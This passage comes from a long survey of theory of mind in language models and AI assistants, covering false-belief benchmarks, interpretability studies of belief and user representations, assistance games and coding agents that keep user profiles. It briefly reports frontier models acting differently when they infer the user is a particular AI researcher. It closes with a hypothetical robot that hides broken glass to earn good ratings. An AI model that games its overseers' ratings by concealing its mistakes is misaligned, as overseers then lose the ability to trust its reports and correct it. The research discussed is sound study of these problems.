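The first column shows that a 2026 model, prompted directly, still made many mistakes on these tests, especially in the long household records of MMToM-QA. Describing the procedure to the model was not enough to fix this. When Qian and colleagues put similar rules into a prompt and let GPT-5.4 keep the record in its own words, it averaged 77.7%. With this prompt, it scored slightly higher than UserHarness on BigToM, but on MuMA-ToM it scored lower than it had with no special prompt.

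The results in the middle column make it unclear how much UserHarness infers. Rules with no language model scored higher than GPT-5.4 on four of the five collections, and adding GPT-5.4 to the rules gained at most 6.5 percentage points on any of those four. The rules' average is low only because they could not parse BigToM's varied wording. Each BigToM question has two answer choices, so random guessing there would have raised the average to about 84%.

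Qian and colleagues wrote separate rules for each collection and refined the rules-only version on the test questions, without looking at the answers. Some rules reflect how a collection was made. In ToMi and Hi-ToM, people in the same room see everything that happens in it. In MuMA-ToM, a message that sends someone to the right place is a sign of helping, and one that sends them to the wrong place is a sign of hindering. By that rule alone, a flatmate who honestly but wrongly told the woman her keys were in the drawer would count as trying to hinder her.

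The researchers therefore supply the observation channel and the belief update, while the language model mostly reads the text. With help from Qwen3, a 32-billion-parameter model, the score on BigToM rose from 7% to 95%. Qian and colleagues found it best not to rely on the model for more than this. When they let models overrule the rules, accuracy fell because many of the conclusions the models rejected were correct.

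Qian and colleagues describe the rules for each collection as a way to translate different formats into a common form, rather than as solutions to particular questions. They also acknowledge that the rules' success may mean existing benchmarks overestimate models' theory of mind. A harder test would be to fix the rules first and then apply them to stories in an unfamiliar format. In a real home, a system would also have to work out for itself what people notice, forget and misunderstand.

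### Whether the tests measure the right thing

A model can score well on false-belief tests because it saw similar stories and their answers in training. Such stories are widely available online, and later models may train on any new set that researchers publish. Kosinski's forty tasks were new in 2023 but have been public ever since. Generating new items by program, as Prunty and colleagues do, reduces this risk, but a model may still recognise the type of story.

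Low scores can come from bad questions. Sclar and colleagues had to correct wrong answers in ToMi and add sentences saying where the containers were. Gu and colleagues point to an implausible BigToM story in which a man showing a documentary on a projector doesn't notice a power cut. The format can also matter. In *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question*, DeepSeek-R1 did much better on Hi-ToM without the multiple-choice options.

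A correct answer does not show how the model reached it. *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) finds that a model's success on false-belief tasks depends partly on components that detect any mismatch between a representation and the present state of the world, whether or not a mind is involved. This may not matter for an assistant that only needs the right answer.

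Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024) argue in *Position* that most benchmarks test "literal" theory of mind, the ability to predict what someone will do, but that "functional" theory of mind, the ability to adapt to that person, matters more. We can usually assume that people who can predict what someone will do will also use that ability to adapt. Riemer and colleagues measure functional theory of mind by regret, the reward lost by not responding to a partner in the best way.

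In one example, Llama 2 70B Chat played rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who made the same move a hundred times in a row. It predicted the opponent's next move correctly 92% of the time. If it had acted on its predictions, it would have scored only 0.12 points per round less than perfect play. Instead it scored 0.86 less, while random play would have scored 1 less. A simple program that kept a table of past results scored 0.08 less. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls this the "knowing-doing gap", and the models that failed to apply Mary's ignorance when predicting her shopping showed a similar gap.

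Models have improved since then. Sohail and colleagues had 251 people and several language models play strategic games as an employee who chooses whether to work or shirk while an employer chooses whether to inspect. A program played the employer and took into account what the player expected it to do. GPT-5 earned about as much as people did. GPT-4.1 earned much less, but caught up when the prompt made it predict the employer's choice before making its own.

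The prompt may have helped GPT-4.1 use its predictions, but it also raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's earnings by more than half, even though Gemini's predictions were worse than chance. This suggests that a model can adapt well without predicting well. Earnings also rose with how often a player switched between working and shirking, so part of the benefit may have come from being less repetitive.

Sohail and colleagues had GPT-5 and people play rock-paper-scissors against opponents that reasoned at three levels of sophistication. GPT-5 outscored people against all three, and its lead grew as the opponents became more sophisticated, because people did slightly worse and GPT-5 did better. This directly answers Riemer and colleagues, at least for one model and one kind of game. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026) also finds that GPT-5 does better than people at acting so that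 someone else forms a particular belief, though Gemini 2.5 Pro does worse than people.

The comparison with people is limited because the human players had three or four seconds to choose each move and believed they were playing against another person, while the models had no deadline. The opponents also followed fixed programs, which are easier to learn than a human partner who gets bored, changes her mind or notices that someone is trying to predict her.

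Prediction tests remain useful even if Riemer and colleagues are right, because a low score for adaptation doesn't show whether a model misread its partner, misjudged what would help, or failed to use a correct inference. If an assistant doesn't mention the hook, its designers need to know whether it wrongly inferred that the woman had seen the keys move or failed to consider what she had seen. A reminder can fix the second problem, but the first requires a better way to model what she can observe.

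## What language models represent about beliefs and about their users

Researchers can also look for the source of a model's mistakes in the numbers it computes as it reads. They have studied these numbers to learn how models infer what characters in stories believe, and whether models build a representation of the person they are talking to.

### How a model works out what a character knows

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token it computes a long list of numbers, called an activation, and revises it in dozens of successive layers. Components called attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. The last token's final activation determines what the model writes next.

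In activation patching, researchers run a model on two texts, copy an activation from one run into the other, and see how the answer changes. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to short stories about two characters. In one, Bob fills an opaque container with beer, and then Carla fills another with coffee. If Bob can't see what Carla is doing, the model should answer "unknown" when asked what he believes her container holds.

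The researchers concluded that Meta's Llama 3 70B answers such questions with a mechanism they call a lookback. It works like a cloakroom ticket, with one half attached to the coat and the other half kept by the owner. Suppose the question is what Carla believes her own container holds:

1. The model labels the characters, containers and drinks by their order in the story. Carla is the second character, and coffee is the second drink.
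2. It stores the labels "second character" and "second container" at the word "coffee", along with the label "second drink".
3. The question mentions Carla and her container, so copies of their labels reach the last token. Attention heads match these copies to the ones stored at "coffee" and retrieve the label "second drink".
4. A further lookback uses that label to retrieve the word "coffee" itself.

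One experiment tested at which layers the activation carries the label and at which it carries the word. In a second story, Carla comes first and fills her container with tea, so the correct answer is "tea". The researchers copied the last token's activation from this run into the original one. Copying it after layer 56 of 80 changed the answer from "coffee" to "tea", so the activation already contained the word. Copying it between layers 34 and 52 changed the answer to "beer", which is wrong for both stories but is the first drink in the original. At those layers, the activation must have carried the label "first drink".

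Some stories also include a sentence saying that Bob can observe Carla's actions, so he should know about the coffee. Another lookback seems to connect the question to this sentence. Up to layer 23, replacing the sentence's activations was enough to change the answer from "unknown" to the drink. After layer 31, replacing the activations of the question and answer tokens was enough. Between those layers, the researchers had to replace both, as expected if the model was matching information stored at the sentence with information stored at the later tokens. Because the stories had only two characters, the researchers could not determine exactly what information the model then retrieved.

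Prakash and colleagues also analysed two other models and found that the mechanism applied to stories from BigToM. Each of their main experiments used 80 stories that the model answered correctly, so the results explain its successes better than its mistakes. The stories also stated who could see whom, so the model did not have to infer this.

### Outdated beliefs, photographs and Python variables

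Bob doesn't know what Carla's container holds, but he has no false belief about it. Sahin and colleagues studied false beliefs, mainly in the model Qwen2.5 14B, and compared them with other things that can go out of date. In one story, Alice sees a food truck on Elm Avenue and drives away, and then the truck's owner moves it to Juniper Lane. The model has to say where Alice would go to find it. In another version, someone photographs the truck before it moves, and the model has to say where the photograph shows it. In a third, a Python program copies a list and then changes the original, and the model has to give a value from the copy.

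Each version has a counterpart in which nothing is out of date, because Alice watches the truck move, the photographer arrives afterwards, or the program gives the same list a second name instead of copying it.

The researchers replaced the output of each of the model's 1,920 attention heads at the last token, one head at a time. They used some pairs of prompts that differed only in whether the belief, photograph or copy was out of date, and others that differed only in the correct answer. The heads that responded to a mismatch with the present state of the world were largely separate from the heads that retrieved the answer. The first group was mostly in layers 29 to 35 and the second mostly in layers 36 to 46. When two prompts differed in both respects, each head's effect was close to the sum of its separate effects (a correlation of 0.98). Gemma 2 27B showed a similar pattern.

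The heads that mattered for outdated beliefs were much the same as those that mattered for outdated photographs (a correlation of 0.76) and for Python copies (0.87). To test whether these heads also carried the same signal, the researchers used steering, which means changing a model's activations to see how its output changes. For each kind of task, they averaged the difference between the heads' outputs when something was out of date and when it wasn't, then added this difference, or direction, to 22 of the heads while the model worked on other prompts.

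On belief prompts, the direction taken from photographs shifted the model's preference between the two answers by 23.2 logits, compared with 20.9 for the direction from beliefs and 15.6 for the one from code. Logits are the scores from which a model chooses its next token, and each additional logit multiplies an answer's odds by about 2.7. The shifts are relative to those from random changes of the same size. The table shows each effect as a percentage of the effect of the direction taken from the same kind of task as the prompts.

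| Prompts | Belief direction | Photograph direction | Code direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 100% | 111% | 75% |
| Photographs | 68% | 100% | 23% |
| Python code | 36% | 39% | 100% |

The photograph direction therefore shifts answers about beliefs at least as strongly as the belief direction does. The other transfers are weaker, which suggests that the three tasks share only part of their signal.

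The signal seems to direct later heads to the old location without encoding that this is Elm Avenue. When Sahin and colleagues removed it from false-belief prompts just before the last few layers, the retrieval heads attended more to the truck's current location than to its old one. The researchers suggest that this signal selects the old or the current value, and that a lookback then retrieves the word. But because there were only two locations, they could not rule out a simpler bias towards one of them.

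In people, a brain region called the right temporoparietal junction responds more strongly to false beliefs than to outdated photographs, which many researchers take as evidence of specialised processing. Sahin and colleagues found nothing comparable in the models, but they caution that belief-specific circuits may still exist, because they replaced the heads' outputs only at the end of the prompt. By then, the model had already processed the statement that Alice drove away and may have inferred that she missed the move. Any processing specific to minds could occur during that inference, which the photograph and code versions do not require.

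The stories also followed only one character through one change, but an assistant has to track the woman's belief about the keys separately from her flatmate's. It cannot tell from a general mismatch signal whose belief is out of date.

### Whether a model represents its user

Another way to study activations is to train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a property from them. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, used probes to look for a user model, a language model's internal representation of the person it is talking to. They had GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 write 13,900 conversations in which a simulated user had a given age group, gender, level of education or socioeconomic status. They ended each conversation with an unfinished sentence such as "I think the age of this user is" and trained probes on Llama 2 13B's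 activations at the last token of that sentence. On new conversations, the best probes identified the attributes 94% to 98% of the time.

They also steered the model towards contrasting users, such as a man and a woman, and had GPT-4 judge which of two answers suited which user. GPT-4 was right on 93% to 100% of the questions. In one example, the model first suggested both direct and connecting flights to Hawaii. After they steered it towards a user of low socioeconomic status, it claimed there were no direct flights.

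Chen and colleagues then built a dashboard that showed people what the probes inferred about them during a conversation. With 19 participants, the probes were right about age, gender and education 78% of the time after six turns. But all the participants were adults with degrees and 11 were women, so guessing "adult woman with a degree" for everyone would have been right at least 82% of the time.

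Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, tested how much of the probes' accuracy on the simulated conversations could come from the wording alone. Garg trained a classifier on how often words, pairs of words and short strings of letters appeared in each conversation. The classifier used no language model, but it did almost as well as the probes, and slightly better on education.

| Attribute | Wording alone | Published probe | Always guessing the commonest answer |
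|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 98% | 98% | 25% |
| Gender | 92% | 94% | 50% |
| Education | 97% | 96% | 33% |
| Socioeconomic status | 96% | 97% | 33% |

The model computes its activations from the conversation, so they contain traces of the conversation's wording. If simulated children often mention homework, a probe can detect the word "homework" even if the model has drawn no conclusion about the user's age. When Garg trained the classifier on conversations written by GPT-3.5 and tested it on ones written by Llama 2, its accuracy fell to between 76% and 90%, so it had partly learned GPT-3.5's style, which has little to do with users.

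These results don't show that Llama 2 lacks a user model. If it did infer users' ages, a probe would probably score about 98% too. The wording already reveals so much that a probe can gain at most eight percentage points, which is too little to distinguish a model that infers age from one that doesn't. Garg points out that a better test would use conversations in which the wording doesn't reveal the attribute.

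Garg did not reanalyse the steering experiments, which show that the directions found by the probes affect the model's answers. But a direction that makes the model recommend dresses might represent topics associated with women rather than the user's gender.

In *user awareness in frontier models*, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues report that frontier models, including Claude Sonnet 5, can behave differently when they infer that the user is a particular AI researcher. For example, they may become less suspicious of potentially harmful requests or report less confidence about their own behaviour. The effects vary between models and between researchers. These effects show that some models use information about who is asking, but not how the models represent that information.

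### Extracting what a model believes about its user

Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, look for a user model in a way that doesn't require anyone to label the users. Their method assumes that if a model has formed beliefs about a user, someone should be able to transfer those beliefs to a copy of the model that has never seen the conversation. It works as follows:

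1. The model reads a conversation and answers multiple-choice questions about the user. The method averages its answer probabilities over several wordings and orders of the options. The result, b, is the model's belief about that attribute.
2. A matrix A compresses the model's activation h at the end of the conversation into a list of 128 numbers, the user vector: v = Ah. This is a 32nd of the activation's original length.
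3. A second copy of the model receives the same questions without the conversation. A matrix B adds the user vector to this copy's activation: h′ = h₂ + Bv.
4. Training adjusts A and B, but not the model, until the second copy's answers b̂ are as close as possible to the first's. The measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence D(b‖b̂), which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical.

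Holmov and colleagues trained the method on about 50,000 texts, a mix of real chatbot conversations and prompts designed to provoke misbehaviour. The questions covered 13 attributes, including gender, income, emotional state and trust in AI.

They then tried to change the model's beliefs. For instance, to make it treat a man as a woman, they subtracted the average user vector for men from the average for women and added the result through B. In Llama 3.1 8B, this steering changed 78% of the answers about the chosen attribute, compared with 21% for steering with the raw activations and 13% for a random change of the same size. The advantage over raw activations was smaller in two other models, at 23 percentage points in OLMo 3 7B and 13 in Qwen3 8B.

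The edits were not very precise. In Llama, they also changed 37% of the answers about the other 12 attributes, so editing how the model represents a user's income may also change the user's apparent education or mood. The comparison with raw activations also gives the new method an advantage, because its training rewarded it for influencing answers to these same multiple-choice questions, while steering with raw activations involved no such training.

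Some evidence suggests that the user vector affects more than those answers. In examples of open-ended writing, changing it altered a story's protagonist and a film recommendation. Changing the user's inferred intent also affected how often Llama refused requests.

The study also gives another reason to distrust simulated users. Holmov and colleagues trained probes on prompts that began with an explicit clue about the user. These probes scored 0.99 out of 1 on similar prompts, but only 0.43 at predicting what Llama believed about users in natural conversations. Probes trained on user vectors from natural conversations scored 0.67 on such conversations and 0.70 on the explicit clues. Holmov and colleagues compared these probes with ones trained on random numbers, but that comparison does not rule out Garg's explanation that the wording reveals the answers.

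The method recovers the model's representation of the user, which may be wrong. When Holmov and colleagues decoded the average user vector, the default user in all three models was a middle-income European man with no political leanings, though the models' confidence in most of these attributes was low. A woman in Lagos who asks about train times might therefore get answers suited to a European man. The method isn't trained on users' true attributes, so it could reveal the model's mistake only to someone who already knew where she lived.

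### Translating activations into text

Probes and user vectors cover only the attributes that researchers thought of in advance. Other tools let people ask questions in ordinary language about a model's activations. *LatentQA* (2024) trains a copy of a language model to take the original model's activations as input and answer questions about them. It extracted facts about a subject 32 percentage points more accurately than linear probes did. *Predictive Concept Decoders* (2025) first reduces the activations to a small set of concepts, such as "explosives" or "violence", which people can read to see what information an answer relies on.

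In *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) used a decoder to identify a language model's beliefs about its user. They are concerned that an assistant might, for instance, infer that a user is paranoid and then reinforce the user's fears. The decoder identified such beliefs better than asking the model directly did. It also predicted how the model would behave after researchers edited its activations, which would be harder to do by only guessing from the wording.

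These tools learn from examples with known answers. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a method from Anthropic that doesn't use such examples in its main stage of training. One model describes an activation in words, and another tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions that allow accurate reconstruction. In the versions evaluated, the reconstructions captured 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations. The descriptions often mentioned a user's gender or occupation when the context implied it.

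The method helped uncover a false belief about users in an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one conversation where it replied in Russian, the descriptions suggested that the model had taken the user for a native Russian speaker before the user mentioned vodka. It still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". They found the likely cause in its training data, where someone had translated foreign prompts into English but left the replies untranslated.

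Fraser-Taliente and colleagues confirmed this explanation by other means, which matters because the descriptions often include invented details. A description might correctly report that a text is about Korean history but name a source that the text never mentions. Researchers can check such details against the text, but not claims about what the model believes, so they give more weight to general themes and to claims that recur over several tokens.

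### What the user believes and wants

Most of this research is about what kind of person the user is. But for an assistant in the flat, representing what the woman currently believes about her keys is more useful than estimating her income. The research post *(How) do LLMs track user beliefs?* (2025) notes that earlier studies of models' internal mechanisms concentrated on characters in stories. It examines how models represent users' own beliefs over the course of a conversation, and whether changing that representation changes what a model does.

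Kwon (2026), in *They Infer What You Meant*, studied what a user wants from a reply. In one example, a user shares a birdhouse they built. One version of the message opens with pride in the birdhouse and the other with a request for blunt criticism, but both end with the same words. Kwon used 60 objects and eight ways of expressing each wish, and tested each probe on wordings excluded from its training data.

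In all six models tested, from 3 to 14 billion parameters, a probe identified what the person wanted with 100% accuracy. A classifier that counted words did no better than chance, so this result avoids the main problem with the earlier user probes. But these messages stated what the person wanted. In a harder version they only implied it, such as by mentioning that the object was a present for the person's mother or was going into a portfolio. The probes were then right 87% to 95% of the time, and the word-counting classifier was right 65% of the time.

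The models did not always act on this information. Three of them offered unwanted feedback to 35% to 43% of the people who only wanted recognition, and the other three to 7% to 18%. *SimpleToM* found a similar gap between recognising what a character knew and predicting what she would do. Kwon adds that an unwanted suggestion isn't always a mistake, since a warm reader might offer one too.

Steering the three worst models towards recognition raised the share of suitable replies from 57–65% to 85–98%. But it also suppressed criticism that people had asked for. The share of requests for criticism that received any feedback fell from about 80% to about 10% in the two Qwen models, and from 68% to 42% in Llama 3.1 8B.

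In the smallest model, Qwen2.5 3B, the probe worked perfectly at layer 24, but steering had no clear effect there and worked only from layer 28 onward. Kwon suggests that the model represents the person's wish before using it to choose a reply, but acknowledges that the same delay might occur with information that models do act on.

Changing the prompt worked nearly as well as steering. An instruction that spelled out what the person wanted raised Qwen2.5 3B's share of suitable replies from 65% to 93%. A vaguer instruction to consider what the person was looking for lowered the share to 45%, apparently by prompting the model to offer help.

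## Helping someone whose beliefs the assistant has inferred

Suppose the woman calls from the shower, "Could you get my keys out of the drawer?" A household robot that follows her words exactly will search the drawer and come back with nothing, but one that has inferred her mistake can bring the keys from the hook. If she hasn't asked for anything and walks to the drawer herself, an assistant can tell her the keys are on the hook, ask what she is looking for, or stay silent if she probably wants something else. The best choice depends on what she believes, what she wants and how much an interruption bothers her.

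### The assistance game

Researchers often analyse such choices as an assistance game. A person and an assistant act in the same environment and share a reward function, but only the person knows at the start what it is. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, trace the idea to papers from 2014 and 2016. At each step t, the person takes an action aₜᴴ, the assistant takes an action aₜᴿ, and both receive a reward that depends on θ, the details of what the person wants. The assistant tries to maximise the expected total

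E[Σₜ γᵗ⁻¹ R(sₜ, aₜᴴ, aₜᴿ; θ)]

where γ discounts later rewards. The total depends on what she wants and not on her opinion of the help, so the assistant gains nothing by merely appearing useful. It also has a reason to find out what θ is. Once a designer fixes a model of how the person acts, the game becomes a POMDP for the assistant, in which θ is hidden and her actions are evidence about it.

The assistant will misread that evidence if its model of the person is poor. Laidlaw and colleagues tested several models of the player in a version of Minecraft, where the player builds a house from a plan that the assistant can't see. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible plans. A simulated player that approximated Boltzmann-rational choice finished 79% of a house in three minutes, while real players finished 25%. The best assistants were trained with a simulated player that combined planning with imitation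 of real players. This simulated player finished 26%.

The resulting assistant predicts the plan and the player's next action, then uses both predictions to choose its own action. Real players needed significantly fewer actions with its help than alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human. If the assistant built a wall too high and the player removed one block, the assistant removed others at the same height.

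However, in this game only the player's plan is hidden from the assistant. The player sees every block, so they can't have a false belief about the house. To help the woman with her keys, an assistant must also infer what she believes.

### When to speak

Suppose that telling her where the keys are saves her 30 seconds if she wants them and thinks they are in the drawer, and that any interruption takes 15 seconds of her time. If p is the probability that she both wants the keys and holds the false belief, the expected gain from speaking is 30p − 15 seconds, so speaking is worthwhile only if p is above 0.5.

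In the earlier calculation, p was 0.40 before she moved and 0.64 after she headed for the drawer. The assistant should therefore stay silent at first and speak once she heads for the drawer. A different assumption about what she saw can reverse the decision to speak.

| Situation | p | Expected gain from speaking |
|---|---|---|
| Before she moves | 0.40 | −3 seconds |
| She heads for the drawer | 0.64 | +4 seconds |
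| Same walk, if she had a 90% chance of seeing the keys move | 0.25 | −7 seconds |
| Same walk, if she certainly saw them move | 0 | −15 seconds |
| Same walk, if she certainly didn't | 0.80 | +9 seconds |

An assistant will never tell her about the hook if it wrongly assumes she sees everything. If it wrongly assumes she sees nothing, it will expect to save her nine seconds when it may delay her by seven.

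The assistant can also wait to see what she does at the drawer. If she takes out a pen, it has avoided a pointless interruption. If she starts rummaging, it can still speak, and waiting was the better choice as long as the message still saves her at least 22 of the 30 seconds. Asking whether she wants her keys has no advantage, because the question would interrupt her as much as the message would. Questions are more useful before the assistant does something that is hard to undo.

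Ying, Jha and colleagues (2024), in *GOMA*, turn this kind of decision into a general rule. Their assistant imagines how the person's plan would change if she learned a fact, and calculates

value of sharing the fact = D(plan after learning it ‖ present plan) − C

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two plans and C is the cost of communicating. If the woman wants her gloves, learning about the keys changes nothing she does, so the assistant stays silent. The rule measures how much her plan changes rather than how much time she saves. It can therefore overrate a fact that would send her to a different pair of gloves the same distance away.

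Twelve people tried the assistant in a simulated household, where they had to find objects for tasks such as setting a table. They finished faster with it than with any of the alternatives. One alternative mentioned random objects whose locations the person didn't know. It did no better than an assistant that never spoke, because participants stopped paying attention to it. This alternative and the main assistant both tracked what the person didn't know, so the comparison shows the value of also inferring goals and plans. It also suggests that how much an interruption hurts can vary, since irrelevant messages can make people ignore useful ones.

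Angelopoulos, Hellou and colleagues (2025), in *Robot, Did You Read My Mind?*, tested a robot that corrects false beliefs. In an online simulation, 110 people told a robot which of two toys to tidy up first, but fog hid the room and they didn't know the toys had changed places. Of the four versions of the robot, two mentioned the swap, and one of these also asked what to do next. The other two didn't mention it, and one of them said it was picking up the toy the person had suggested, although it had found the other one.

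People rated both robots that mentioned the swap as more transparent than both robots that didn't. The effect on trust was less clear, with a significant difference between only one pair of robots. But a robot could report the swap without modelling anyone's beliefs, by announcing whenever an object is not in its usual place. The ratings therefore show that people like to hear about such changes, but are little evidence of the value of inferring what people believe. The study also didn't measure whether the explanations helped people finish the task.

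### Following the intention behind an instruction

People leave much of what they mean out of their instructions. In an example from *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Tan, Ying and colleagues, 2024), someone puts three plates on a table and asks for "the forks and knives", so a sensible helper brings three of each.

The assistant, CLIPS, assumes that the speaker has a plan for both of them and mentions only a few of its steps. For each possible goal, it works out such plans and uses a language model to estimate how likely the speaker would be to say those words given each plan. It uses Bayes' rule to combine these estimates with evidence from the speaker's actions, then chooses the action with the lowest expected cost across the goals that remain plausible. If a player asks for one red key but needs two to reach the likely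 goal, CLIPS fetches both.

CLIPS updates its estimate of the speaker's goal using only what she does and says. Otherwise, an assistant that has stood still so far might treat its own stillness as part of her plan and conclude that she doesn't need help.

The table shows the average probability that each version assigned to the true goal in 30 key-and-gem puzzles and 25 household tasks.

| Evidence used | Puzzles | Household tasks |
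|---|---|---|
| Words and actions | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| Words only | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| Actions only | 0.31 | 0.25 |

On the puzzles, 100 human raters averaged 0.67. GPT-4V, an OpenAI model from 2023, scored 0.29, although it received the instruction and a picture of the scene. Assistants that took instructions literally needed plans about 1.5 times as long as those of CLIPS. These tests used a simulated player as the speaker, so they don't show how much time CLIPS would save real people.

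CLIPS infers goals and plans but not false beliefs. It calculates the speaker's plan from the true state of the world, and no such plan includes fetching keys from a drawer that doesn't contain them. To understand the request the woman makes from the shower, it would have to calculate her plan from what she believes.

### Changing what a person sees

An assistant can also correct beliefs without saying anything. Reddy, Levine and Dragan, in *Assisted Perception*, introduced a method called assistive state estimation, which changes what a person observes. It chooses the observation õ that should bring the person's belief closest to the assistant's own:

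õ = the observation that minimises D(b_assistant(s) ‖ b̂_person(s|õ))

Here b̂_person is the assistant's prediction of what the person will believe after seeing õ. The assistant doesn't need to know what the person wants at that moment, because it only tries to make their belief accurate and leaves the decision to them.

To make this prediction, the assistant needs a model of how the person interprets observations. After each practice task, the person reveals what they were trying to do. The method then searches for a way of interpreting the observations that would make their actions sensible. Twelve people tried the method on four tasks. The researchers specified the person's difficulty in the first two, and the method had to learn about it in the other two.

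| Task | Difficulty | What the assistant showed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising digits | Only one row of pixels appears at a time | Informative rows first | 74.2% correct, against 71.7% with rows in random order |
| Driving game | The video is sometimes delayed | A prediction of the current view | Better driving (p < 0.001) |
| Finding a place on a grid | The person doesn't know where some objects are | Landmarks the person knows | Reached the goal faster (p < 0.01) |
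| Lunar Lander | People seem to underestimate tilt | An exaggerated tilt indicator | Less tilt on average (p < 0.05) |

Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure the participants' beliefs, so something else about the display might have helped. They could check beliefs only in simulation, where a simulated blind user navigated a house by hearing about nearby objects. When the method chose which objects to describe, the user reached the goal every time instead of 73% of the time. The probability the user gave to their true location rose from about 18% to 49% (geometric averages).

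Showing people something other than the raw truth is risky because the display is right only for the person the assistant has modelled. Suppose a player perceives two-thirds of any tilt, so the assistant shows a tilt of 10° as 15°. If she learns to read the indicator accurately, or a colleague who reads it accurately takes over, the display will make that player believe the tilt is 15°. The method can update its model, but only after the player has made mistakes. Reddy and colleagues report that adapting to the display tends to improve users' performance.

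The assistant can also be wrong about the world. If it mispredicts the road during a video delay, the driver sees a bend that isn't there and may not realise that the picture is a guess. Car mirrors, by contrast, carry a warning that objects may be closer than they appear. In the Lunar Lander task, the assistant changed only the tilt indicator, so players could still see the lander's true angle.

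Later methods count the cost of correcting a belief. Zhu and colleagues' assistant for forgetful users pays a small penalty for each reminder, and *GOMA* corrects only beliefs that affect the person's plan. Çelikok, Oliehoek and Kaski (2022), in *Best-Response Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Bayes-adaptive POMDPs for Centaurs*, point out that a person may reject good help if her beliefs differ too much from the assistant's. In their model, the assistant proposes an action a, and the person overrides it if

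V(b) − Q(b,a) > c

where V(b) is the value she expects from her own best choice, Q(b,a) is the value she expects if she accepts the proposal, and c is the cost of overriding it. Suppose a self-driving car takes a detour because it knows that a road is closed. A passenger who doesn't know this may take the wheel. The car can prevent this by explaining the detour, but only if the explanation is worth the effort.

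The same inequality lets an assistant steer someone without explaining anything. In an example from Çelikok and colleagues, a passenger wants to go to a vegan restaurant but will give in to temptation if the car passes a doughnut shop. The car can take a slightly longer route to avoid the shop, and the passenger will accept it if overriding the car is too much trouble.

This passenger has asked for help eating healthily. Without such a request, the detour would be paternalistic, because the car would be deciding which of the passenger's desires to count as a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument implies that behaviour alone can't show which desires are mistakes. The car could instead explain the detour and let the passenger choose. Çelikok and colleagues tested their approach only on simulated people.

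### What a person thinks the assistant is doing

If the robot sets off towards the hook, the woman may guess that it is fetching her keys and stop looking for them. *On the Utility of Accounting for Human Beliefs about AI Intention* (Yu, Kasumba and colleagues, 2024) describes an AI designed to take such guesses into account. For example, a person and an AI need both a hydrant and a fire extinguisher to put out a fire. The hydrant is close to both of them. An AI that expects the person to take the hydrant whatever the AI does will make a long trip to the extinguisher. But if the person can tell what the AI is doing, the AI can head for the hydrant and let the person get the extinguisher.

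People often find an AI's intentions hard to read. When 300 participants watched recorded moves on a grid and guessed which of two goals an AI was pursuing, they were right only 55% to 60% of the time for AIs not trained to make their goals obvious. Training an AI to do so raised their accuracy. The training worked best when it was based on the assumption that people expect human-like movement rather than the shortest route.

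Yu and colleagues then had 400 people each play a game with an AI in which the two had to reach matching goals without communicating. The AI that accounted for people's beliefs about its intentions did significantly better than one that modelled only their behaviour (p < 0.0001).

In simulations, an AI scored lower when it assumed the wrong kind of partner. When the partner tried to infer the AI's goal, the AI that accounted for this scored 0.77 and the one that didn't scored 0.66. When the partner ignored the AI's intentions, the first AI scored 0.58 and the second scored 0.63.

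### Coding assistants that remember their users

Language-model assistants can learn about a user over many conversations. *ToM-SWE* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) pairs a coding agent with a second agent that reads earlier sessions, keeps a profile of the user's intentions and preferences, and advises the coding agent when consulted. The profile might record, for example, that the user wants small edits and a test for every new function.

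The main test used 500 real software problems with deliberately vague instructions. GPT-5 played the users, following 15 profiles based on real developers. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the coding agent, the pair solved 59.7% of the problems, compared with 18.1% for the coding agent alone. (The paper's introduction gives 57.4% and 13.5%.) On a similar test without earlier sessions, the pair solved 63.4% and the coding agent alone solved 51.9%.

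Access to the earlier sessions explains only part of the larger gain. With each of the three language models tested, a coding agent that could search those sessions did worse than the pair. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, searching reduced the share of solved problems from 18.7% to 14.4%. When a single agent handled both the code and the information about the user, it solved 27% of 100 sampled problems.

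The rest of the gain may not come from understanding the user, because none of these comparisons included a second agent that gave advice on the problem without knowing anything about the user. Better questions may also have helped. The simulated users knew the full description of each problem, and some would answer only one question, so an agent that knew this could choose its question more carefully.

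Zhou and colleagues also gave the system to 17 professional developers for three weeks. The developers accepted 74% of its 174 suggestions in full and another 12% with changes. The study had no control group, so it can't show whether they worked faster or wrote better code with the system. Suggestions tended to fail when the request was extremely vague.

Despite its name, the system mainly models goals and preferences. It could learn that a developer likes short functions, but these tests don't show whether it would detect that she is mistaken about which file contains a bug. Correcting that mistake might save her more time than matching her style.

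The profiles also raise privacy concerns, because the system stores complete sessions and analyses users' emotional states. Zhou and colleagues recommend asking users for consent, telling them what the system stores and letting them delete it. The profile could also stay on the user's computer while the coding agent runs elsewhere.

A home assistant that tracks beliefs would need even more intimate records. To infer whether the woman saw her keys move, it would have to record when she was in the shower and whether the bathroom door was open. She may reasonably decide that saving four seconds isn't worth letting it collect that information.

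## Training AI on the judgements of people who see only part of what it did

Suppose a woman trains her household robot by rating its work every evening. One day it breaks a glass and pushes the pieces behind the fridge. She sees a clean kitchen and gives the robot full marks. Her rating depends on what she thinks the robot did, so the robot learns both to clean and to hide broken glass.

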